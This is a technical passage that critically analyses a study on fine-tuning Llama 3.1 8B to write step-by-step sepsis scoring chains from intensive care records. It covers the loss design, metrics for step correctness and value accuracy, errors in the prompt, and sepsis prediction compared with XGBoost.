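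Heimann and Jacob studied a legal task whose proportions resemble those of the sepsis chain. Citations made up 81% of the tokens that counted towards the loss, and the answers the model was supposed to learn made up only 5%. They grouped tokens by role, averaged the penalty within each group and then averaged across the groups:

L = (1/K) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_(t in c) penalty_t

K is the number of groups and n_c is the number of tokens in group c, so each group contributes equally regardless of its length. These are their results with Llama 3.1 8B, the size of model that the Heidelberg study uses:

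| Training | Score on the trained facts (0.5 is chance) | Share of citations recalled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Every token equal | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Every group equal | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| Answers only | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The model learned the facts much better when the groups were balanced, and its recall of citations did not drop. When trained only on the answers, it learned the facts almost as well but recalled fewer citations than before training. On legal questions from jurisdictions outside the training data, balancing raised the score only from 0.60 to 0.61. Balancing mainly helped the model remember specific facts, whereas a sepsis model has to apply a rule to new patients.

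If a developer divided the sepsis chain into template wording, measurements and decisions, the same formula would give each decision about 6.5 times its present weight and each template word about 0.4 times. This would probably make little difference to how well the model follows the rules, because the Heidelberg model already applies the thresholds almost perfectly with equal weights. Giving the second day's measurements more weight would not help much either if the first day's record lacks the information needed to forecast them.

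A developer who wanted to give the verdict extra weight would also have to find the right token. The word "This" after the second total already reveals a septic verdict, so extra weight on "develop" in the last sentence, the obvious choice, would mostly go to a word that the model can already predict. Staniek and colleagues went further and trained a model on the verdict alone, with no chain, and it predicted sepsis about as well as the models that write one.

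### Whether the patient's readings count towards the loss

Fine-tuning software can include the input in the loss or exclude it. Staniek and colleagues write about errors on the "target inference chain", which suggests that they computed the loss only on the chain, but they do not state that they excluded the readings and the question.

Including the input tokens in the loss could matter a good deal, because the input is probably much longer than the chain. An entry such as "DBP at time -22.37: 49.0" takes about 14 tokens, so 200 readings in a day would take about 2,800, compared with roughly 600 for the chain. If every token counted, less than a fifth of them would belong to the chain, and much of the training would go into predicting when nurses took readings and what they recorded. That might help the model forecast measurements, which is a similar task, but it would leave a smaller share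 of the training signal for the scoring rules. Anyone repeating the study would need to establish which tokens counted before comparing results.

### Settings and cost

Staniek and colleagues put adapters of width 16 on all the linear layers of Llama 3.1 8B, which adds about 42 million trainable weights, or roughly 0.5% of the model's size. Each training step randomly drops a tenth of the values entering the adapters, which makes the model less likely to depend on a few of them.

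The learning rate, which controls how far the weights move in one step, was 0.000002. Heimann and Jacob used a rate ten times as high for the same size of Llama but stopped after three epochs, or passes through the training data. The Heidelberg setting allowed up to ten passes through 15,000 examples, so the model could see each patient's chain ten times.

One training run took 60 hours on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, though the first version of the study listed 40 hours. If the run used all ten epochs, each example took about 1.4 seconds. The researchers estimate that the chip consumed 24 kWh, or 35 kWh including the rest of the computer and cooling. The larger figure is about what an electric car uses over 200 kilometres. They put the resulting carbon dioxide emissions at 14 kg. These estimates exclude any earlier runs needed to choose the settings, but a university group or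 a hospital could still afford to repeat the training.

### Why a low loss does not identify the computation

The loss depends only on the probabilities the model gives to the tokens of the training chains. Two models that give these tokens the same probabilities therefore have the same loss, even if they compute those probabilities differently.

One network might predict the second day's total of 9 by adding the six subscores in the text, 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 + 4. Another might work out the organ scores again from the measurements, without using the written subscores. If both give "9" a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 0.01 for each. Training may reach one of these solutions more easily than the other from the model's starting weights, but nobody can tell from the final loss which one it reached.

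A network that had only memorised the 15,000 training chains would fail a test on new patients, but both of the networks above would pass, because each applies a valid method to any patient.

The loss does give the model some reason to use the chain, because the correct text in training contains the second day's real measurements, which are not in the input. A model that ignored these measurements and predicted sepsis at its base rate, about 7% of windows, would have an average loss of about 0.26 at the first word that reveals the verdict. A model that also used the first day's readings could do better, but it could not get close to zero, because those readings don't determine who will be septic the next day. A loss near zero at that word therefore means that the model is using something from the second day's text.

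The model could base its verdict on the measurements, the subscores or the totals. In chains generated by code, all three normally lead to the same verdict, so the training data don't favor any of them. The first half of the chain provides even less evidence of what the model relies on, because everything in it follows from the readings in the input. A model could write the whole first-day calculation correctly and then use only the total.

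In use, the model also has to produce the second day's measurements itself. It might forecast 150 ml because the man's urine output has been falling hour by hour, or because his whole record resembles those of patients who became septic, whose chains often include a low urine output. In the second case, an internal prediction of sepsis would have shaped the measurement that then appears in the chain as the reason for sepsis. Both routes can give "150" the same probability and therefore the same loss.

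The formula is also the same wherever the training text comes from. In *MedCritical*, Su, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the same objective to fine-tune a small medical model, making the chain and the answer likely given the question. A larger model wrote the chains from a prompt that included the correct answer and an instruction to reason step by step towards a conclusion. The small model therefore learned to reproduce reasoning written by a model that already had the answer. In the Heidelberg study, by contrast, code computed the subscores from the measurements and the totals from the subscores, but a network can learn to reproduce the resulting text without learning that procedure.

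Li and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey of reasoning data. The data determine what a model could learn from each example, but not whether the model later uses what it learned to answer. They regard a visible chain as only suggestive evidence of how the model works.

To tell the two networks apart, a researcher needs a chain with inconsistent steps. The researcher could change the man's written kidney subscore from 4 to 0, leave the urine output at 150 ml and let the model continue. A network that adds the written subscores would give a total of 5, and one that works from the measurements would give 9. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct chains includes no such cases, although some training methods designed to improve faithfulness do.

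## Measuring whether each written step follows from the one before

The training loss can't show how a model reaches its answers, but a program can check the text it writes one step at a time. This is what derivation correctness measures. For a single step, let p be the written premises, c the written conclusion and f the rule:

derivation correctness = (number of chains where c = f(p)) / (number of chains tested)

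For the kidneys, p is the urine output and the creatinine, f is the pair of SOFA thresholds, and c is the kidney subscore. For the total, p is the six written subscores and f is addition. For the verdict, p is the rise in the total and the suspected infection.

This measure does not depend on the patient's real condition. If the model forecasts a urine output of 600 ml for the 75-year-old instead of 150 ml and therefore predicts no sepsis, the chain gets a full score, although the man is septic. A prompted model could also get a full score by copying the worked example from its prompt word for word, because that example is consistent too. Value correctness, which compares the written numbers with the record, would catch both failures.

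The verdict can also be right when a step doesn't follow from the one before. If the model writes 150 ml but gives the kidneys 3 points instead of 4, the total becomes 8 and the verdict is still sepsis. The program marks the kidney step wrong and the later steps right, since they follow from the 3, so each mistake is counted only once even if it changes later steps.

In the revised version of their study, Staniek and colleagues no longer describe this measure as a test of faithfulness.

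### Reading the numbers out of the text

The marking program finds each number by the fixed keywords beside it, which suits the fine-tuned model. The prompted models have seen the template's wording only once, followed by the instruction "Only answer like in the given example". If a prompted model gives a correct subscore but words it differently, the program may not find it.

*When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) describes how this happens with models that label security logs. The small model TinyLlama wrote "Threat Type:" where the marking software searched for "THREAT_TYPE:". The software dropped the answer without raising an error and counted the example as a misclassification.

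How often parsing fails depends on both the model and the task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser could not read 25.2% of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3's answers on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 7.4% of the 70-billion version's. On the easier ARC-Easy questions, the figures were 0.3% and zero. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) asked models to grade relevance in a prescribed format, and also found that the 8-billion Llama often failed to follow it and a 70-billion one occasionally did. These tasks ask for a single answer, whereas a sepsis chain contains dozens of numbers.

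Formatting errors probably explain little of the 70-billion-parameter model's shortfall in the Heidelberg study. The program found a platelet count within 5% of the real one in 96.6% of that model's chains, so it could read those sentences, but the clotting subscore followed from the written count only 76.3% of the time. The results for the small DeepSeek model are more doubtful. Its first-day dopamine dose matched the record in only 7.8% of chains, although the right answer for most patients is 0 and the other prompted models matched at least 75% of the time. Staniek and colleagues say that all the models in their main comparison kept to the template, but such a low rate suggests the program often failed to find the number.

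The program accepts numbers within 5% of the expected value. For SOFA this nearly always requires an exact match, because subscores are whole numbers up to 4 and a one-point error in the total is within 5% only when the total is 20 or more. Staniek and colleagues chose this margin after plotting the ratio of forecast to real totals, which showed that a 10% margin would accept wrong totals, such as 9 instead of 10.

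The same margin allows larger errors for SAPS-II, where totals are higher. If the written points add up to 40, the program accepts any total from 38 to 42. Under the SAPS-II formula, a total of 40 corresponds to a 25% risk of death and 42 to 29%.

*From Scores to Steps* (2025) also checks medical calculations in stages, but more strictly. The stages include the choice of formula, the values taken from the patient's notes and the arithmetic. Its questions come from MedCalc-Bench, a test set covering 55 medical calculators, which allows a 5% error in its own marking. The paper replaces this with a tolerance that depends on how many decimal places the model writes, up to two. A logit of −1.45 in place of −1.409 passes the Heidelberg check but would fail this one. The paper uses a language model as the checker, which handles free wording better than a keyword search but can make mistakes.

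### Giving the model the correct chain up to a point

A model can easily score well on ordinary derivation correctness for the second day by forecasting that every measurement will stay the same, repeating the first day's subscores and reporting a rise of 0. Staniek and colleagues therefore also measure forced derivation correctness. They supply the gold-standard chain up to an organ's last measurement and let the model continue from there to the tested step.

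For the 75-year-old's kidneys, the supplied text ends with the second day's urine output of 150 ml and creatinine of 0.4, and the model has to write the score, which should be 4. To test the verdict, the researchers let the model continue through the total and the difference.

The fine-tuned model passes this test almost perfectly, with forced scores between 0.996 and 1.000 on every second-day step. The prompted 70-billion Llama gives a more interesting result:

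| Second-day step, Llama 70B with one-shot prompting | Own chain | Correct chain supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Lung subscore | 0.307 | 0.827 |
| Kidney subscore | 0.737 | 0.773 |
| SOFA total | 0.868 | 0.984 |
| Change in the total | 0.891 | 0.477 |
| Sepsis verdict | 0.909 | 0.727 |

When given the correct chain, the model nearly always writes the right total but then gets the difference between two small numbers wrong more than half the time. The 0.891 it reached on its own chains probably came from forecasts of little or no change. The prompt's worked example may add to the problem because its last line reads "increased only by -1", an odd pattern to imitate for a patient whose score goes up.

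The higher subscores in the right-hand column also need some caution. The supplied text includes the correct first-day subscores, and organs often score the same on both days, so a model can often be right by copying the first day's subscores without applying any threshold. For the 75-year-old, five of the six subscores do not change. Forcing also supplies only true premises, so it can't show what the model would do with a false one.

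### Results for single steps

On the first day's SOFA steps, the six subscores and the total, the fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights scored between 0.966 and 1.000. The same Llama with one-shot prompting scored between 0.516 and 0.693, and the 70-billion version between 0.302 and 0.893. Me-LLaMA ranged from 0.258 to 0.777. The DeepSeek model, an 8-billion Llama trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, managed only 0.165 to 0.381. The revised version adds Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model from April 2026, which is the newest and generally the strongest of the prompted models. These are some of the derivation scores from both definitions:

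| Model | SOFA: nervous system | SOFA: circulation | SAPS-II: heart rate | SAPS-II: total | SAPS-II: logit | SAPS-II: probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 1.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama 8B, one-shot | 0.693 | 0.516 | 0.322 | 0.532 | 0.065 | 0.301 |
| Llama 70B, one-shot | 0.803 | 0.696 | 0.548 | 0.322 | 0.083 | 0.859 |
| Me-LLaMA 8B, one-shot | 0.520 | 0.258 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 0.166 | 0.750 |
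| DeepSeek distill 8B, one-shot | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.551 | 0.013 | 0.024 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, one-shot | 0.983 | 0.822 | 0.845 | 0.222 | 0.074 | 0.947 |

Some of the prompted models' better scores in SAPS-II are less impressive than they look. The small Llama reached 0.862 for potassium, 0.866 for white blood cells and 0.903 for bilirubin, but only 0.270 for systolic blood pressure. Most patients earn 0 points for the first three, and the worked example gives 0 for each, so a model that always writes 0 does well on them. Blood pressure varies more, so a model has to apply the thresholds to score it correctly.

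Every prompted model fails at the logit. The prompt shows the formula worked out for one patient, with a total of 37 and a logit of −1.409. For a new patient, the model has to multiply, take a natural logarithm and add, but the template has no place to write intermediate results. The best prompted model scores 0.166, and the fine-tuned model scores 1.000.

Staniek and colleagues regard this as the kind of compositional, non-linear inference that fine-tuning makes possible and one-shot prompting does not. A simpler explanation may be that the model learned a table of totals and logits without learning to take a logarithm. The logit depends only on the total, and the 13 items in the chain can produce fewer than 150 different totals, so with 15,000 training examples the model would see each one about 100 times on average, and the common ones far more often. A table works just as well for this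 purpose, but the result is little evidence that the model could apply a formula to inputs it had never seen. The researchers could check by removing every chain with a particular total, such as 52, from the training data and then testing the model on patients with that total.

The last step, from logit to probability, may be harder than it looks. A model that copies the example's final two numbers, −1.409 and 0.196, gets the probability step right for any patient, because 0.196 follows from −1.409. It gets the logit right only for patients with a total close to 37. Copying would explain a high probability score alongside a very low logit score, though a strong model such as Qwen may just be better at the probability formula.

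### Fluent reasoning that contradicts its own rule

Staniek and colleagues also gave the same prompts to the 8-billion-parameter version of HuatuoGPT-o1, the medical model trained by reinforcement learning. It did not follow the template and instead wrote a section of thinking followed by a final response, so the program could find no subscores to mark.

In the published example, a patient with a suspected infection did not develop sepsis. HuatuoGPT-o1 gave a current SOFA total of 4 and a worst-case total of 6 for the next day. It wrote that this was a one-point increase and that sepsis requires two. It then wrote that the suspicion of infection "overrides this requirement" and predicted that the patient would develop sepsis.

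Both steps are wrong, since 6 minus 4 is 2 and an infection can't replace the rise in SOFA under Sepsis-3. But the verdict does follow from the two totals, because a rise of 2 with a suspected infection meets the definition. A checker that used only the totals and the verdict would therefore pass this chain. To catch the fault, it also has to check the stated difference.

The researchers chose this one example and could not measure how often HuatuoGPT-o1 makes such mistakes. They also tried Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, which produced strings of variable names and numbers that did not form sentences. That is unusual for a model trained to follow instructions and may reflect a technical fault in how they ran it.

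### From single steps to whole chains

A doctor reads the whole chain, so the share of chains with a mistake somewhere matters more than the score for one step. The fine-tuned model's first-day subscores give these error rates:

| Subscore | Derivation correctness | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous system | 1.000 | 0.0% |
| Circulation | 0.998 | 0.2% |
| Lungs | 0.995 | 0.5% |
| Clotting | 0.966 | 3.4% |
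| Liver | 0.993 | 0.7% |
| Kidneys | 1.000 | 0.0% |

Between 3.4% and 4.8% of chains contain a faulty subscore, or 102 to 144 of the 3,000 test windows. Clotting errors alone affect 3.4% of chains, so that is the total if every other error falls in a chain that already has a clotting error. The total rises to 4.8%, the sum of the error rates, if no chain has more than one error. If the errors are independent, it is 1 − (0.998 × 0.995 × 0.966 × 0.993), or 4.7%.

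The second day adds six more subscores, whose error rates sum to 5.9%, so the range for both days together is 3.4% to 10.7%. The clotting rate is almost the same on the two days (0.966 and 0.967), which suggests that the errors occur in the same patients both times. If so, the true figure is probably well below 10.7%.

The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama derived the first-day lung subscore correctly in 30.2% of chains, so at least 69.8% of its chains contain a faulty subscore. If errors in the subscores were independent, only about 8% of its chains would have all six first-day subscores right, compared with about 3% for the small prompted Llama.

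### Why the clotting score disagrees with the platelet count

The fine-tuned model is weakest at calculating the clotting subscore, which is surprising because this subscore depends only on the platelet count and four thresholds. The model never gets the kidney subscore wrong, even though it requires two numbers.

The model's clotting subscore matches the subscore computed from the record in 99.9% of chains, and its written platelet count matches the real count in 99.7%. At most 0.4% of chains can therefore have either number wrong, yet 3.4% fail the check that the subscore follows from the platelet count. In about 3% of chains, or roughly 90 patients' windows, both numbers match the answer key, but the rule gives a different subscore for the written platelet count.

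If so, the inconsistency is probably in the answer key or the marking, and missing values are the most likely source. The code gives an organ 0 points when there is no usable value for it. If the code also writes 0 into the chain as the platelet count, the score contradicts the rule, which assigns 4 points to a count below 20. A model that reproduces the answer key exactly would then fail the derivation check.

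A false 0 for bilirubin or creatinine would do no harm, because low values are healthy. A false 0 would matter for blood pressure and the coma score, where low values are bad, but intensive care staff record those for nearly every patient.

The forced results fit this explanation. When the researchers supply the correct chain up to the platelet count, the model's second-day clotting score rises from 0.967 to 1.000, as expected if the forced test compares the model's subscore with the answer key instead of recalculating it from the count.

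A parsing fault could produce a similar pattern, for instance if the program misreads default values printed without a decimal place. Counts that fall exactly on a threshold, such as 150, are probably too rare to account for 3% of patients. These explanations are inferences from published averages. Anyone with the data and the study's code could quickly find the cause by printing the hundred or so chains that failed.

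If the missing-value explanation is right, the score understates how well the model applies the rules. Excluding clotting errors, only 0.7% to 1.4% of first-day chains contain a faulty subscore. But the model would also have learned to write that a patient has no platelets and normal clotting, a claim no doctor would accept.

### How fair the comparison is

The fine-tuned model learned from 15,000 worked examples, while each prompted model had one. The comparison therefore tests fine-tuning against prompting, and is weak evidence of which model is better at following rules. Staniek and colleagues fine-tuned only the 8-billion-parameter Llama, in one version that works from text alone and two that add a separate forecasting model. They did not fine-tune the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Me-LLaMA or Qwen, any of which might do just as well after the same training. Me-LLaMA's earlier medical training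 might then help or make no difference.

The researchers gave only one example because more would have exceeded the models' context limits, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Llama 3.1 accepts about 128,000 tokens, though, and a patient's readings and reasoning chain probably take a few thousand, so the limit may have come from the other models or from the researchers' hardware memory. A trial with five or ten examples, including some septic patients, would show how much of the gap comes from showing the models only one patient, who does not develop sepsis.

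The examples also teach conventions that the prompt doesn't explain, such as the default values for missing measurements. If a prompted model writes "not measured" instead, it describes the record more accurately but is marked wrong.

#### Mistakes in the SAPS-II prompt

The faulty age list in the prompt affects most patients. *New Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II)*, an online reference page, gives the full set of published points:

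| Age | Published points | Points in the study's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 40–59 | 7 | 12 |
| 60–69 | 12 | 15 |
| 70–74 | 15 | 16 |
| 75–79 | 16 | no entry |
| 80 and over | 18 | 18 |

The journal table *Simplified Acute Physiology Score (SAPS II) and expanded version* lists the same published points, and ClinCalc's *SAPS II Calculator* also gives 15 points to patients aged 70 to 74. Whoever wrote the prompt seems to have left out the 7 and moved each of the next three values up one band.

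A model that follows the list therefore gets the age points right only for patients under 40 and those aged 80 or over. The results are close to this pattern. The five prompted models got age right for only 9.4% to 20.0% of patients, although it is the simplest step in the score. Even Qwen scored only 0.171 on age, compared with more than 0.8 on heart rate, blood pressure and urine output. These age scores should not count against the models, because they mostly reflect the mistake in the prompt.

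The lung step has a similar problem, because the prompt's table gives 0 points to patients without breathing support and the answer key does not. The two strongest prompted models do badly on this step (0.286 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and 0.287 for Qwen), possibly because they are marked wrong for following the table. The potassium entry also differs from the published score, giving 5 points for an abnormal value instead of 3, though this affects fewer patients.

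The Sepsis-3 prompt has only a minor flaw. It correctly defines the rise as two points or more, but its closing reminder is to check whether the total "changed by 2", which could include a fall or exclude a rise of 3.

Correcting these mistakes would narrow the gap but not close it. Qwen scores 0.845 for heart rate and 0.822 for circulation in SOFA, two steps that don't involve the age list, while the fine-tuned model scores at least 0.998 on both.

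#### Models the study left out

The comparison includes no commercial models because, according to Staniek and colleagues, the privacy policy of PhysioNet, which distributes MIMIC-III, prohibits testing them. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) forbids researchers to share the data with third parties, including through a company's API, and strongly recommends running models on their own machines. It also says that third-party services must not retain the data, which suggests that some such services are acceptable. Earlier guidance, PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023), suggested Azure OpenAI, with human review of the data switched off, or Amazon Bedrock. The rules were therefore probably less absolute than the study implies, although leaving out commercial models was the cautious choice.

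They also don't prevent anyone from running a larger open model locally. Qwen outperformed the older models on most SOFA and SAPS-II steps, which suggests that newer models need less help with the thresholds. The strongest models of late 2026 might come close to the fine-tuned Llama with only a corrected prompt.

A researcher could test this without hospital data, because derivation correctness depends only on the rule and the numbers in the chain. They could invent 3,000 patients whose platelet counts and urine outputs cover every threshold, then send the made-up records to any commercial model without a privacy agreement.

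## Comparing the written numbers with what happened to the patient

A chain gets the same mark for derivation correctness whether its numbers are true or invented. To check the numbers themselves, Staniek and colleagues compare each one with the patient's record. They call the result value correctness:

value correctness = (number of chains where the written value is within 5% of the true one) / (number of chains tested)

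The true value comes from the answer key, so it is either a measurement from the record or a score the code calculated from such measurements. The 75-year-old man passed 150 ml of urine on the second day, so the marking program would accept a forecast of 145 ml but not 140 ml.

### Today's numbers and tomorrow's

The fine-tuned model has the first day's readings in its input and reports them almost perfectly. It has no readings from the second day, and most of its numbers for that day are much less accurate. The last column shows the 70-billion-weight Llama with one-shot prompting:

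| Value | Fine-tuned 8B, first day | Fine-tuned 8B, next day | Prompted 70B, next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma score, eyes | 0.998 | 0.712 | 0.710 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 0.993 | 0.274 | 0.197 |
| Platelets | 0.997 | 0.364 | 0.300 |
| Creatinine | 0.998 | 0.395 | 0.347 |
| Urine output | 0.966 | 0.133 | 0.077 |
| Bilirubin | 0.999 | 0.811 | 0.166 |
| Dopamine dose | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.966 |
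| Kidney subscore | 0.997 | 0.553 | 0.620 |
| SOFA total | 0.979 | 0.203 | 0.176 |

On the first day, the fine-tuned model scores above 0.96 on everything except the dose of norepinephrine, a blood pressure drug, where it scores 0.909. It gets mean arterial pressure right in 99.3% of chains, even though the chain leaves out all the working for that number. The prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama gets it right in 21.9%.

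SAPS-II needs only one day's data, and the fine-tuned model does equally well on it, with a value correctness of about 0.99 for the probability of death. The model's probability therefore nearly always agrees with the code's. This score does not show whether one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% died, because that would require comparing the predictions with the deaths in the record.

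The next-day SOFA total is often wrong because it is the sum of six uncertain subscores. The fine-tuned model gets each one right in 55% to 95% of chains, depending on the subscore. If the errors were independent, all six would be right in about 16% of chains, and the total would be right in a few more because some errors would cancel out.

The study's figure for the change in the total, 0.151, looks too low. The first-day total is right in 97.9% of chains and the next-day total in 20.3%. Both should therefore be right in at least 18% of chains, and in those chains the change should be right too. The marking may mishandle some changes, perhaps the negative ones.

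### Why the forecasts are poor

Part of the problem is the training text. For the man's second day, it states that urine output "will be 150.0", although he passed 1,095 ml the day before. The chain doesn't explain the drop because the code copied the figure from the second day's record. The model can learn a rule from the scoring steps, but from the forecast step it can learn only which numbers tend to follow readings like these, and it learns to state one of them with the certainty of a measurement.

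Training on 15,000 examples improved the forecasts less than it might appear from the table. For the coma score, the fine-tuned model barely beats a model prompted with one example, and for platelets and creatinine it gains only 5 or 6 percentage points. The large gain, in bilirubin, probably has more to do with missing tests than with forecasting. The prompted 70-billion Llama copies the first day's platelet count almost perfectly but gets the first day's bilirubin right in only 27.5% of chains, probably because most patients had no bilirubin test and the answer key therefore contains the default value of 1. A model that has learned this default can use it again for the next day and be right whenever nobody runs the test.

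Other next-day scores are high for similar reasons. Most patients receive no dopamine, so a forecast of 0 is usually correct. A model that repeats the first day's number also gets full marks whenever the code has carried that number forward.

The 5% margin also makes the forecasts look worse than they are for some purposes. If a patient passes 1,200 ml and the model forecasts 1,000 ml, the marking program counts an error, though both amounts earn 0 points and a doctor would treat them alike. An average error in millilitres would show how far off the forecasts are.

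A range would better reflect the uncertainty in the forecast, but the template has room for only one number. A hospital could approximate a range by running the model 100 times on the same patient, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If 30 of the chains forecast less than 200 ml and the other 70 more, the doctor would know how uncertain the 150 is. This would take 100 times as much computing, and someone would first have to check that the 30% matches how often such patients really pass less than 200 ml.

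### Adding a separate forecasting model

The Heidelberg group had already built a model for this kind of forecast. In *Early Prediction of Causes (not Effects) in Healthcare*, Staniek, Fracarolli and colleagues (2024) proposed a method without a language model that forecasts the measurements and then applies the definition to them with ordinary code. Their forecaster divides the first day into 24 hourly slots with one value per variable. It predicts all 131 variables for the next hour, uses those predictions to predict the hour after that, and continues to the end of the second day.

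In the hourly table for MIMIC-III, 89% of the cells are empty, and 101 of the 131 variables have no value in more than 90% of the hours. Only six variables, including heart rate and blood pressure, have a value in most hours. The forecaster fills each gap with the variable's average and marks it as filled. Many of the measurements SOFA needs come from laboratory tests, so the forecaster often has only one or two real readings.

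When the group trained the forecaster with teacher forcing, where each prediction starts from the correct earlier values, its squared error on the SOFA subscores was 9.24. The error fell to 2.50 when they trained it on its own earlier predictions, which it has to rely on in use. The second method works well for the forecaster because its outputs are continuous numbers, so training can adjust the earlier predictions along with the later ones. The fine-tuned Llama writes discrete tokens and still learns its forecasts by teacher forcing.

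Staniek and colleagues combined this forecaster with Llama in two ways. In the pipeline version, the forecaster stays fixed and its predictions go into the prompt as text. In the multimodal version, a small connecting network converts the forecaster's hourly outputs into vectors of the kind that Llama uses for words, and places them before the text. Training then adjusts the forecaster, the connecting network and Llama's adapters together. These are the next-day results:

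| Next-day value | Text only | Pipeline | Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coma score, eyes | 0.712 | 0.743 | 0.789 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 0.274 | 0.289 | 0.294 |
| Platelets | 0.364 | 0.383 | 0.396 |
| Creatinine | 0.395 | 0.424 | 0.455 |
| Urine output | 0.133 | 0.152 | 0.183 |
| Kidney subscore | 0.553 | 0.451 | 0.473 |
| SOFA total | 0.203 | 0.220 | 0.243 |
| Sepsis, F1 | 0.254 | 0.272 | 0.309 |

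The forecasts improve a little in almost every case, and the multimodal version improves most. F1, which the next part explains, measures how well the model finds septic patients.

The kidney subscore gets worse even though the forecasts of urine output and creatinine both get better. Value correctness counts forecasts close to the true value, while the subscore depends on which side of a threshold a forecast falls. For a patient who passes 450 ml, which earns 3 points, a forecast of 300 ml is far off but still earns 3 points, whereas 520 ml is closer but earns none if creatinine is normal. The forecaster may produce more close forecasts and also more misses that cross a threshold. Urine output has no 1-point or 2-point level in SOFA, so a miss across the 500 ml line alone can change the sepsis verdict. The prompted 70-billion Llama scores 0.620 on this subscore, higher than all three fine-tuned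 versions.

With the forecasts in its prompt, the pipeline version also reports the first day's urine total less accurately, getting it right in 76.1% of chains, down from 96.6%. It may be confusing the two sets of urine figures. The multimodal version's accuracy falls less, to 88.0%.

The chain gives no reason for the forecast in either version. In the pipeline version, a doctor could at least compare the 150 ml in the chain with the forecaster's number in the prompt. The multimodal version predicts better, but the forecast enters the model as vectors that nobody can read.

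The forecaster may also have learned little about how treatment works. In 2024, Staniek and colleagues raised and lowered the doses of three blood pressure drugs in its input and compared the forecasts. Forecast blood pressure did not change significantly. Only a few other variables did, such as the dose of a heart rhythm drug, and the effects were small.

### How many septic patients the model finds

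The sepsis verdict is the number most likely to affect a patient's care. Of the 3,000 test windows, about 219 are septic. The text-only model's sensitivity, the share of septic cases it catches, is 0.263, and its specificity, the share of other cases it correctly clears, is 0.936. That gives roughly these counts:

| | Model predicts sepsis | Model predicts no sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Septic the next day | 58 | 161 | 219 |
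| Not septic | 178 | 2,603 | 2,781 |
| **Total** | 236 | 2,764 | 3,000 |

The model predicts about the right number of septic cases, 236 against an actual 219, but mostly picks the wrong ones, with 161 missed cases and 178 false alarms. Derivation correctness for the verdict is 1.000, so in all 339 of these chains the verdict follows from the rise in the total and the suspected infection, and a doctor who checked that step would find no error.

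About 25% of the model's alarms are correct, compared with 7% if it had picked the same number of windows at random.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is useless here because a program that always answers "no sepsis" is right in 92.7% of windows but never finds a septic patient. Every model in the study's main comparison scores lower, between 69.2% and 88.6%. The text-only model's accuracy, calculated from the table, is 88.7%. The study gives 86.8%, which is the share of all verdicts that are true negatives, so the calculation may have omitted the septic cases the model caught.

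F1 ignores the true negatives, which make up most of the accuracy figure:

F1 = 2 × caught / (2 × caught + false alarms + missed)

For the text-only model, this is 116 / (116 + 178 + 161), or about 0.25. Always answering "no sepsis" would score 0, always answering "sepsis" would score 0.14, and a perfect model would score 1.

Among the prompted models, how well a model applies the rules has little to do with how well it predicts sepsis. The 70-billion Llama applies the rules better than the small prompted Llama on most steps, but its F1 is only 0.108 because it catches about 26 septic cases and raises about 236 false alarms. The small prompted Llama reaches 0.231 and Me-LLaMA 0.220. They catch about 73 and 100 septic cases respectively, more than the fine-tuned model, but raise roughly 345 and 590 false alarms. HuatuoGPT-o1, scored only on its verdicts, reaches 0.204. The fine-tuned model's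 lead over the small prompted Llama and Me-LLaMA is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048 and 0.043).

Adding the forecaster raises sensitivity to 0.386, or about 85 septic cases caught, with about 217 false alarms. These counts are approximate, since they give an F1 of 0.325 and the study reports 0.309. With only 219 septic windows, chance could easily move either model's sensitivity by six percentage points. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

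### Predicting sepsis without writing the chain

If writing out the steps helped the model predict sepsis, a model without them should do worse. Staniek and colleagues tested this by training a version of the multimodal model on the sepsis label alone, with a simple yes-or-no output in place of the text. They also trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the same first-day data:

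| Model | F1 | Ranking score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, text only | 0.254 | – |
| Chain, multimodal | 0.309 | – |
| Label only | 0.277 | 0.820 |
| XGBoost, hourly data | 0.300 | 0.831 |
| XGBoost, summary features | 0.332 | 0.856 |

The closest comparison is between the multimodal model with the chain (0.309) and without it (0.277). The chain may help slightly, but with so few septic cases, a difference of 0.03 could be due to chance. XGBoost does best when it has summary features: the average, minimum, maximum and number of readings in each of three parts of the day, plus the changes between the averages. The number of readings may be useful because staff measure more often when they are worried about a patient.

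A hospital that wanted only a risk score would therefore have no reason to choose the language model. XGBoost also takes far less compute to run, and it gives each patient a score, so the hospital can decide how many false alarms to accept. The chain ends in a yes or no, so the hospital can't adjust this. But unlike XGBoost's score, the chain shows the doctor the forecast behind the alarm, and the doctor can reject it. If the chain predicts kidney failure from a urine output of 150 ml, and the doctor knows that the patient's catheter was blocked, the doctor can easily dismiss the alarm.

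The earlier forecasting study supports the same conclusion. Staniek and colleagues compared predicting the SOFA total directly with forecasting the measurements and computing the total from them. Forecasting the measurements was slightly better on one hospital database and slightly worse on the other, MIMIC-III. On MIMIC-III, both methods were typically off by about 1.6 points, a large error when a rise of 2 points decides the label.

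In the later study, Staniek and colleagues conclude that the 24-hour horizon limits performance more than the choice of model does. The similar F1 scores suggest that the choice of model matters little, but the horizon may not be the main obstacle. In the 2024 experiments, the best forecaster's error was only about 3% higher over the last 16 hours of the forecast than over the first eight. If distance in time were the main difficulty, the error should grow much faster. Sparse data and label errors, such as a false rise in SOFA when staff first run a test on the second day, would also limit every model in the table. Testing a 6-hour or 12-hour horizon on the same patients would help separate these causes.

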